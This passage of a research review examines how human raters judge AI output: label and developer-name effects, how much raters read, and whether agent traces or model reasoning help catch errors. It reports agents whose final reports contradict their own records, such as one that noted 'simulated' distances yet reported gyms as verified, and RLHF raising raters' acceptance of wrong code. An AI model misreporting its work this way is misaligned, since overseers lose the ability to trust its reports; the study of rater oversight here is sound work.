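The best comparison is academic peer review, where researchers have run a controlled test with real names and expert raters. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a single economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. Reviewers saw the paper with only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name.

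The name affected who agreed to review the paper. According to *Pandora's Box*, the researchers invited 3,300 people and 821 agreed. The acceptance rate was 38.5% when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. People who accept because of a famous name may judge the paper differently from those who accept without one. To avoid this problem, the researchers randomly assigned one of the three versions to each person who had agreed without seeing a name.

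When reviewers saw the name of a famous author, Smith, 23% recommended rejecting the paper. The share was 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw the name of an unknown author, Inoua. The odds of rejection were about six times as high under Inoua's name as under Smith's. The reviewers were researchers judging work in their own field, and they had access to the whole paper.

A name can still influence experts who have the full text. The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, since readers can't see how carefully a paper's analysis was done, and an author's record is some evidence of that. But an effect this large is hard to explain if the name only mattered in close decisions.

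The same may not hold for AI. The experiment used only one paper, and few names in any field are as prestigious as a Nobel laureate's. Reviewers may also have worried about offending an eminent colleague or hesitated to overrule one, and neither concern applies to a chatbot. People can also try a developer's model for themselves every day, so their opinion of it may depend less on fame.

The version without a name makes it possible to measure each name's effect separately. Compared with no name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 points, and Inoua's raised it by 17. A test of AI developers' names would also need a version without a name. If an answer won more often when labeled as OpenAI's than as a start-up's, comparing only those two names could not show whether OpenAI's reputation had helped it or the start-up's obscurity had hurt it.

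## Does a label saying that AI or a person wrote the text change the rating?

A source label can say only that AI or a person wrote a text, without naming a developer. Researchers have tested such labels many times, usually by assigning them at random to the same text. Some experiments found that readers favoured text labelled as human-written, and others found no clear difference.

### Experiments that found an effect

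In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people how much they trusted written answers to health questions. Each person read 12 answers, some by professionals and some by OpenAI's GPT-4o, each labeled as written by a human or by AI. Some labels were false, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The real author made a bigger difference, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62 across both labels. When the labels were true, GPT-4o's answers still averaged higher, at 3.78 against 3.67.

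Eye tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it said human and at the answer more often when the label said AI, so the AI label may have made them read more warily. According to the paper's appendix, the human label read "Human Professionals", which implied expertise as well as a human author, so the labels were not evenly matched. Because every answer had a label, we also can't tell from the experiment whether one label raised trust or the other lowered it.

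Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how labels affected 556 people's judgements of literary style. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Participants saw both versions and picked the one that better matched the style. They picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels so that GPT-4's text was labelled as human-written.

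The difference between the last two figures, 13.7 points, is the effect of moving the human label from one text to the other. The text with the human label received 52.2% of the choices when the label was true and 61.5% when it was false. The average is 57%, compared with the 50% we would expect if labels made no difference.

One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so readers could have been responding to a famous author or a brand. Haverals and Martin ran the test again with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and once more with a label that called the AI award-winning. The bias was about as large each time. But only AI judges took part in these retests, and in the main experiment their bias was 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people. We still don't know how much of people's bias came from the names.

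One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule readers could check, and GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. Labeling that version as human-written did not help it. Only 6 of 33 people chose it, compared with 12 of 31 when it was correctly labeled as AI-written. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that labels matter less when the text is easy to judge.

Labels can also weaken people's preference for AI text. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people human and AI answers to popular questions and told half the participants where the answers came from. People tended to prefer the AI answers, but this preference was much weaker among those who knew the source.

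Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found a similar pattern among 69 readers with a background in machine learning, who rated abstracts of research papers. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust without labels was 0.51 for abstracts written by a language model and 0.38 for those written by the papers' authors. With labels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.78. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in fully AI-written abstracts, but the increase for those was only 0.03. The readers without labels also had to guess who wrote each abstract, which may have made them suspicious of every abstract. They guessed right 35 times out of 98, about as often as chance would predict.

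Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect in *Label Over Logic?*. They gave 505 people 32 comments on news stories, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to tradition. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no labels, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

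| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments with good arguments averaged about 3.8 under every label, so the human label closed about two-thirds of the rating gap between bad arguments and good ones. People who saw either of the last two labels also spent about six seconds less on each comment and may have read less closely. They were about as confident in their ratings as people who saw the other labels.

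This result is surprising because most readers of an unlabelled comment under a news story would presumably assume a person wrote it, so telling them that should change little. Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on an effect of this size.

### Experiments that found no clear effect

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labels affect how much a message changes people's minds. Their 1,601 American participants said how much they agreed with a policy position, such as that colleges should pay athletes salaries. They then read a short argument for it written by GPT-4o. The researchers attributed the argument to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author.

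Agreement rose by 9.4 points out of 100 with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. After adjusting for people's starting views, agreement rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Ratings of the argument's accuracy also hardly differed, at 63.5, 64.8 and 63.9 respectively.

Most people accepted the label they saw: 94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one. This is a generous count, because it includes anyone who had not wondered about the author until they read the questionnaire. When the researchers excluded people who did not accept the label, the estimated drop in ratings from the AI label grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.1 points, but age was one of five characteristics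 the researchers examined, so this difference could be due to chance.

A study of short fiction found a similar result. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. Each reader saw one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude or to nobody. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 when the story was credited to Taylor, 4.52 when it was credited to Claude and 4.37 when no author was named. With 254 readers, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

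The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed that it had taken J. Taylor 148 minutes, the unnamed author 75 minutes and Claude 6 minutes. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more. But if perceived effort strongly affected enjoyment, ratings would have been noticeably lower when the story was labeled as Claude's. Perhaps people who enjoyed the story assumed instead that it had taken longer to write.

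Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was credited to Claude than when it was credited to J. Taylor. Readers with a high opinion of AI showed no such gap.

### Style and label together

Most of these experiments changed the label but kept the wording the same. In ordinary use, an expert's advice also sounds different from a chatbot's. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the style and the label separately. They wrote financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, main reasoning and recommendation the same. Each of 285 people rated four pieces of advice, with labels that were correct, wrong or missing.

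An expert label raised ratings of the message (its readability, reasoning and fit to the situation) by 0.19 standard deviations compared with no label. Expert style raised them by 0.33 compared with AI style. The expert label had a larger effect than style on how knowledgeable the source seemed, raising that rating by 0.23 compared with 0.14 for style. The AI label made no clear difference to any of these ratings.

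The effects of style and label seemed to be largely additive. If so, message ratings for advice with both the expert style and the expert label should be about 0.33 + 0.19 = 0.52 standard deviations higher than for unlabelled advice in the AI style. Letting the effect of the label vary with the style did not improve the statistical model for any of the seven outcomes, but this test was exploratory, and a modest interaction could easily go undetected in a sample of 285 people.

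A second paper, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), appears to analyze the same experiment and does report some interactions between label and style. Wrong labels raised ratings of how well AI-style advice fit the situation by 0.42 standard deviations, and expert-style advice gained much less. Some of this difference would appear even if the effects of label and style simply added together, because a wrong label could attribute AI-style advice to an expert but could only attribute expert-style advice to a lower-rated source. A correct AI label also raised the fit rating of AI-style advice, by 0.40 standard deviations, so the gain may have had little to do with the label being wrong. Treating the effects as additive is a reasonable approximation, but this experiment can't firmly establish that they are.

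When people ranked all three styles side by side, 47.4% put the expert style first, and the share was almost the same among those who saw no labels. Only 7.0% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking, but about a third of participants had seen no source, and the rest may have been influenced without noticing, as in the halo experiment.

### Why do the results disagree?

Five of the experiments compared a human label directly with an AI label on the same texts:

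| Experiment | Texts per person | Human label | AI label | Advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 12 | Human professionals | Artificial intelligence | 0.13 points out of 5 |
| Haverals and Martin | 5 pairs | Queneau | GPT-4 | Wins 57% of choices |
| Nahar and colleagues | 32 | Human | AI | 0.82 points out of 5 on fallacies, none on sound arguments |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1 | Policy expert | Expert AI model | 1.0 point out of 100, not clear |
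| Todasco and Cesare | 1 | J. Taylor, fiction writer | Claude, specialized in creative writing | 0.20 points out of 7, not clear |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. The gap in the fiction study is about 0.14 standard deviations, not far below the 0.2 in the health study. The fiction study also had so few readers that it could have missed a gap three times as large. The policy study was much bigger, and its accuracy ratings make a gap above about 0.2 standard deviations unlikely. A small preference for text labeled as human-written, perhaps 0.1 standard deviations, would fit all three studies.

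Readers who miss a label can't respond to it. In the fiction study, 43 of the 300 people recruited could not correctly identify the stated author. If one reader in seven misses the label, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations shrinks only to about 0.17. Todasco and Cesare found no clear effect even after excluding these people. In the fallacy study, 415 of the 505 participants identified their label correctly, and the main result held among them alone. Inattention matters more outside experiments, where many more people may overlook a label.

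Excluding readers who fail a check on the label can also bias the results. A reader who finds a story mechanical may not believe that a person wrote it, and dropping that reader removes a harsh critic from the human-label group. In the fiction study, 27% of readers failed the check for one of the stories labeled as human-written, compared with 12% elsewhere.

A label can affect ratings even when people see texts one at a time, as they did in the health and fallacy studies. The number of texts each person rates may matter more than whether they see them side by side. Both studies that found no clear effect showed each person a single text. Several ratings per person make a small effect easier to detect, and people who see the label change from one answer to the next may guess what the researchers are testing.

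Subject matter doesn't explain why only some of the five experiments found that the label had an effect. Two used literary writing and two used arguments, and in each pair one found an effect and the other did not.

A label's effect could depend on what is measured. The Chinese label made people trust a chatbot less without making it noticeably less persuasive. But participants in Gallegos and colleagues' study also rated the message's accuracy, and the labels made no clear difference to those ratings either.

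The wording of the labels fits the results better. Both studies that found no clear effect used evenly matched labels. One compared a policy expert with an expert AI, and the other compared a fiction writer with an AI specialized in creative writing. The health and literary studies compared professionals or a famous author with an AI that had no such credentials. The fallacy study is the exception, because its labels were plain and its effect was large.

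The effect of a label may also depend on the quality of the text. Nahar and colleagues found that labels changed ratings only of bad arguments. In the earlier experiment on student essays, the writer's supposed attractiveness also affected ratings most when the essay was poor. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages before anyone read them. If a favourable label mainly leads people to excuse faults, experiments with good texts will understate its effect on raters, whose job includes finding faults.

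### Is it a penalty for AI or a bonus for people?

The experiments that included unlabelled text give little support for the idea that AI labels lower ratings, although researchers often describe these effects as a penalty for AI. In the fallacy, financial and policy studies, text with an AI label got about the same ratings as text with no label. A human or expert label raised ratings in the fallacy and financial studies. In the fiction study, the story credited to Claude scored slightly higher than the unlabelled one.

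If people favor text they know a person wrote, that could also explain why the preference for AI answers shrank in Parshakov and colleagues' experiment. Participants who learned which answers came from AI also learned which came from people, so they may have viewed the human answers more favorably. The abstracts in Akpinar and colleagues' study followed that pattern.

Unlabelled text is not a neutral baseline, though, because many readers guess who wrote it. In the policy study, 31% of people who saw no label thought AI had written the message, and 39% thought a person had. An AI label is likely to lower ratings less among readers who already suspect AI.

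### What can this tell us about developers' names?

These experiments can't show whether raters prefer OpenAI's name to Google's. Both companies make AI, so a general preference for human authors would apply equally to both. Two of the experiments used the names GPT-4 and Claude, but only in contrast to a human author. A developer's name could have a smaller effect than a label saying AI or human, because two chatbots have more in common than a chatbot and a person, or a larger one, because a developer can have a reputation for good or bad answers that AI as a whole does not.

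The results are more useful for improving the test of developers' names proposed earlier. Researchers should describe the developers in equally flattering terms and include flawed answers. If a respected developer's name works like the human label in the fallacy study, an experiment that used only good answers would show no effect.

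## What changes when the rater can read the whole output?

In most of the label experiments, people could have read the whole text in a minute or two, but they may not have. A rater who can see the whole answer may still stop halfway and judge the rest by a name or a neat layout.

### How much of an answer do raters read?

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what 300 people read while choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. The participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, and each earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which came from a well-known collection of human preferences.

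The researchers blurred all the text, and participants uncovered it a little at a time by moving the mouse across it. This is easier to do online than eye tracking, and earlier research found that the two methods give similar results. A word counted as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

By this measure, people read 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the request. They probably took in more than that, because readers barely pause on words like "a" and "the". But the conditions made it easy to read everything. The answers averaged only about 136 words, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the collection and told people to read both answers carefully.

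People skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. These counts must leave out many unread words, since 45% of 136 words is about 61. The skipped words were mostly near the end, especially in rejected answers, so many people seem to have made up their minds partway through.

Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, as some people in a pilot study complained, so the method may have encouraged raters to stop early. But a contractor comparing two 500-word answers on a deadline has more reason to skip text than someone comparing ten short pairs.

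### Does stopping early cause the verdict?

De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognize the worse answer early and see no need to finish it. If so, they have already judged the answer when they stop reading, and they miss little as long as that judgement is right. For example, a rater can reasonably stop reading if an answer about SUVs opens with two paragraphs on motorcycles.

The data would look the same if stopping early caused the verdict. Suppose an answer starts with a dull paragraph and has its best information at the end. A rater who stops reading before then will choose the other answer, and again the rejected answer will have more skipped words.

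Some of the gap may also arise after people have chosen. They went back to the chosen answer in 38.4% of comparisons and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, as if to confirm the choice. Any words they uncovered on that visit would no longer count as skipped, so the chosen answer could end up with fewer skipped words even if people had first read both answers equally.

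Raters who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text (58%) as raters who disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of ratings. Agreement is a weak test of that, because three raters who all stop before a false statement in the last paragraph will all miss it and still agree. The pairs had no gold labels, so nobody knows how many errors the raters missed. An experiment could put the same error near the start of an answer for some raters and near the end for others. If more raters approved the answer with the late error, stopping early would be making their ratings less accurate.

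Slow reading did not guarantee a reliable vote either. Raters who disagreed spent slightly longer on each word (338 milliseconds against 315) and switched between the two answers more often, although rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed. Spending a long time on the page can therefore be a sign of care or doubt.

### What do people do with a preview?

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) let 251 judges decide how much to read. The texts were opinion pieces on remote work, averaging about 275 words, by 21 writers who all had access to a chatbot. Tabach had warned roughly half of the writers that a detection tool would scan their work. Judges saw 150-word previews of two pieces, one from a warned writer and one from an unwarned writer, and could expand either to its full length. They then said which piece they thought a human had written.

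In 76.3% of the 1,999 responses, the judge expanded neither piece. Judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time overall, and 64.1% of the time in the 92 responses where they expanded only one piece. They chose it 54.2% of the time when they expanded both, and about 53.5% when they expanded neither. If reading more had improved people's judgement, reading both pieces should have helped at least as much as reading one. Tabach accepts that the 64.1% may be noise and that some judges may have expanded a piece only to try the button.

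The experiment is weak evidence about ratings of quality, because judges had to say who wrote the text, not which text was better. They also chose whether to expand a piece, so those who read more may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiment suggests that offering people the full text is not enough to make them open it, even when it adds only 125 words.

### Final reports and full records

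An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task and then write a short report on what it did. A rater who reads only the report depends on the agent's own account. The full record of the steps, often called a trace, can contain evidence that the report leaves out.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looked for such evidence in failed runs. In 68 of them, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. In one case, an agent assigned to verify gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but reported the gyms as verified anyway. Someone who read that note would have had reason to doubt the result.

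Finding the line that contains an error can be hard. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) analyzed 2,790 records of agents that research a question in many steps. Of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, 97.3% contained at least one marked error. But retrieval steps, in which the agent gathered information, were the most common, and only 2.9% of them contained an error. If errors were spread evenly, someone who opened ten retrieval steps at random would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing an error.

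People tend to check only a few of the AI's steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review. It also cites a study of four software engineers, who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the AI's output.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of showing people an agent's work. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser for its user.

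In the first study, people used the system's normal display, which lists the plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants working with the agent still got the wrong result in 16 of 31 attempts at three set tasks. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts failed. In one attempt to order a pizza, the agent had added three items to the cart according to the log. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. Because the log was wrong, reading it more carefully would not have helped the participant, who needed to look at the cart.

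In the next study, the researchers replaced the long display with three kinds of summary and asked people whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression because it shows a sensible plan but not whether the agent carried out each step properly.

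Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 people, and it could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy.

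*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found a clearer benefit from a better display. It compared visual versions of ten coding session records with the plain logs from OpenCode, a coding tool. With the visual versions, people were faster and more accurate at answering multiple-choice questions about what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. But people who were asked where an error was already knew there was one, which raters have to work out for themselves.

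None of these studies tested whether raters who see only the final report approve more wrong work than raters who can also open the record. To find out, researchers could take finished tasks with gold labels and randomly assign raters to see only the report, the report and the record, or both with the most relevant lines of the record highlighted. If false approval fell only in the group with highlighting, the raters' problem would be finding the evidence, and access alone would do little good. If access to the record cut false approval from 60% to 45%, about 170 verdicts on wrong outputs in each group, each from a different person, would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

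### Reading every line of a program

A rater can read all of a computer program and still not know whether it is correct. Suppose a one-line program calls any year divisible by four a leap year. The rater can read it in seconds and test it on every year of their life, and it will be right each time. But it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years, and a rater who doesn't know about that exception will approve the program.

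Longer programs have many more cases that a rater might not think to try. In the RLHF experiment on difficult coding problems, raters could read and run the whole program, yet they accepted 30% of the wrong programs before the model's RLHF training and 48% after it. Lang and colleagues' theory was about raters who couldn't see some of what the AI did. With code, the unseen part can be what the program does with an input nobody tried.

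### How long do raters spend on large pieces of work?

Two large evaluations asked people to judge finished professional work, including spreadsheets, slide decks and videos, and reported how long they took over it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation graded the work. They saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained their choices in writing. The main results compared the models' work with a human expert's.

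*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers. Trained workers and subject experts read the client's brief and looked at the supplied files and the freelancer's finished work. They then opened the AI's files on a website that can display dozens of formats, from audio to 3D models. They judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it met the brief as well as the freelancer's. Three people evaluated each project, and the majority decided.

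| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to judge the work | 109 minutes, on first grading a task | 11.4 minutes, with a limit of 20 |
| Average time a professional took to do it | 6.7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Did raters know which work was human? | Not told, but style could give it away | Yes |
| Agreement between raters | 71% | 94.4% |

The experts in GDPval spent about a quarter as long judging the work as a professional would need to do it. In the Remote Labor Index, the proportion was less than 1%.

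The short times partly reflect how bad the AI's work was. Raters had instructions to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, such as a video lasting eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues used the raters' written explanations to classify the failures, and found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Many of these problems are obvious as soon as someone opens the files.

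The 94.4% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because raters passed only 2.5% of the best AI agent's projects, and two raters who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. When raters compared two AI submissions and chose among three options, they spent longer (17.4 minutes) and agreed only 56.9% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case where raters had wrongly preferred the freelancer's work. They also checked every AI submission that raters had passed, which they could do because there were so few.

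AI agents have improved a great deal since then. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that as the work got better, raters would take longer to judge it and agree less often. If raters now spent only 11 minutes on each project, they would be more likely to approve work with a serious but well-hidden flaw. Knowing which work is the AI's could also affect ratings more, because a preference for human work could decide a close comparison but would hardly change the verdict on an empty file.

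The work compared in GDPval was closer in quality, which helps to explain why graders agreed less often. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Experts may disagree even after spending an hour or more with the files. When other experts later reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in about 23% of their ratings.

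Appearance still mattered to these experts. According to their written reasons, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work more thoroughly, the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The new instructions also asked for accuracy checks, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain. A client also has good reason to reject a report with black squares in it. The experts' written reasons may also be inaccurate, since the students in the halo experiment could not tell what had influenced their ratings.

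The graders might also have guessed which model they were judging. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but did not change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who reads for longer is more likely to notice such habits, so longer reading can make a rating less blind even as it helps the grader find errors.

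### Does reading weaken the effect of a label?

If raters treat a developer's name as one piece of evidence among others, the name should affect their ratings less as the text becomes easier to judge. But if the name also changes how they perceive the text, as in a halo effect, it should still have some influence however much they read.

When Morabito and colleagues described a model to people as better or worse than it was, the gap between the groups' ratings narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The paper charts how far each group's average rating moved but does not report the averages after use or test the remaining gap, so it is hard to say how much of the effect was left.

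The narrowing also fits both predictions. Before people used the model, they had only its description to go on, and almost any experience would weaken its influence. People whose model had been undersold also tended to have a better model, so their ratings might have risen even if the description had kept its full influence. After the last task, they were more likely than the oversold group to say that the model had exceeded their expectations (an average of 2.37 against 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 3). Low expectations and a better model could both have contributed.

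The experiment with supposedly American and Chinese chatbots can't show a change in trust, because Liu and colleagues measured trust only before the debate, but its transcripts do show how agreement changed. GPT-5.5, which was not given the label each participant had seen, rated from 0 to 100 how far each of the participants' 1,209 messages agreed with the chatbot's position. Agreement rose by about 9 points a round, and about 1.3 points a round faster under the Chinese label, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreement in the early messages did not differ clearly between the labels, so there was no visible initial resistance to the Chinese chatbot that the debate could have reduced.

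Neither experiment varied how much people could read. In one, everyone did three tasks, and in the other, everyone had three rounds of debate. The peer-review experiment that used Smith's and Inoua's names did not either, since every reviewer had the whole paper.

We can use the earlier made-up numbers to work out what a better test should examine. In that example, a rater expects one developer's answers to be a full point better than another's. The table gives the gap in ratings when the rater sees identical text under each developer's name. The last column adds a half-point halo.

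| What the rater has to go on | Gap if the name is only evidence | Gap if there is also a halo |
|---|---|---|
| The name alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A text that is hard to judge | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A text that is easy to judge | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A text the rater has fully checked | 0 | 0.5 |

The two accounts predict nearly the same result in the first two rows, so an experiment to tell them apart needs raters who can determine whether the answer is right. Researchers could randomly vary the name on the SUV answer and, separately, show raters either a preview, the full answer, or the full answer with the relevant line of the manufacturer's specification. If the name still affected accuracy ratings among raters who had compared the table with the specification, that would be good evidence of a halo.

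The researchers would also need to record what people read, because the name might affect it. In the health study that used eye tracking, people looked at the answer more often when it was labeled as AI. A respected developer's name might instead lead raters to skip the specification.

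## Does showing the model's reasoning help raters spot errors?

A rater who reads every word of the SUV answer still can't tell that one figure applies with the seats up. A website could give the rater more information by showing how the model reached the answer. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. The rater might see that reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model wrote after the answer was written.

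Showing the model's reasoning helps only if it leads raters to accept more right answers without an equal increase in the wrong answers they accept. If both increase equally, the reasoning has only made the answers more convincing.

### Is the reasoning a record of what happened?

Models write out reasoning because doing so makes their answers more accurate. The text can have this effect without describing the computation that produced the answer, even though it looks like a student's working. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites research in which models' step-by-step explanations did not accurately reflect the factors that determined their answers.

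Reasoning that helps a model can also be hard for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on several kinds of reasoning text. Three of the four answered most accurately when trained on raw text from the model DeepSeek R1. But when 100 people each rated one kind of text, those who saw R1's found it the hardest to follow. They gave it 3.46 out of 5 for being able to follow each step, compared with 4.54 from people who saw summaries of the same text.

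According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of a model's reasoning rather than the full text. A summary is easier to read, but it can leave out the step that contains the mistake.

An explanation written afterwards is even less of a record of how the model reached its answer, because its writer starts from the answer and looks for reasons. In that paper's experiment, R1 answered the questions and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations, so the explanations could not have described R1's own process. Yet in 83.0% of cases participants said these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual reasoning text.

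An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, can still be useful. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found the result, so a rater who can follow the proof can use it to check the answer. Faithfulness matters more to a rater who can't follow the steps and takes them as a sign that the model worked carefully.

### The false-trust experiment

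*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested raters in that second position. The researchers gave 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the subjects but would have struggled to solve the problems. Each judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct verdict.

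The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The control group saw only the question and the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one text: R1's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with points for and against the answer. False trust is again the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What raters saw with the answer | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were correct |
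|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (control) | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning text | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Points for and against | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting answers at random would give false trust of 50%. No group did much better than that.

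According to the paper's introduction, reasoning text and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the control condition. In its results, however, false trust was highest in the control group. The researchers suggest that people who knew little about the problems could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer.

The paper also calls reasoning text persuasive but not informative, which is too harsh. People who saw it accepted many more right answers than the control group and about as many wrong ones. False trust fell because a larger share of the answers they accepted were right, even though they caught no more errors. The criticism fits the one-sided explanation a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%, but acceptance of right answers rose much more.

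Only the explanation with points for and against raised acceptance of right answers and noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same as in the control condition, so the explanation seems to have changed which answers they believed without making them more trusting. But each condition produced only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers. With so few, even a 14-point difference between two conditions could be chance, and acceptance of wrong answers fell by only about 7 points.

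Participants' opinions of the reasoning strongly affected their verdicts. They accepted R1's answer 86.7% of the time when they found its reasoning text helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. Their reaction had some basis, since the paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful-seeming reasoning were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. But this 11-point difference in error rates is too small to justify the 51-point difference in acceptance rates.

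### Which flaws do readers notice?

Readers might do better with reasoning about everyday situations. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a situation described by a picture and a short text, along with a model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one planted error. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

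Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% when it included an invented detail, but only 39.4% when it left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of cases when the reasoning was sound. Readers can find a contradiction in the text and check an invented detail against the picture, but to notice an omission they have to work out what is missing. The unlabelled figure in the SUV table is one such omission. Some participants may also have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating.

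A confident tone made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. Still, the effect was largest for omissions, and raters in the 2023 experiment also missed more errors in assertive texts.

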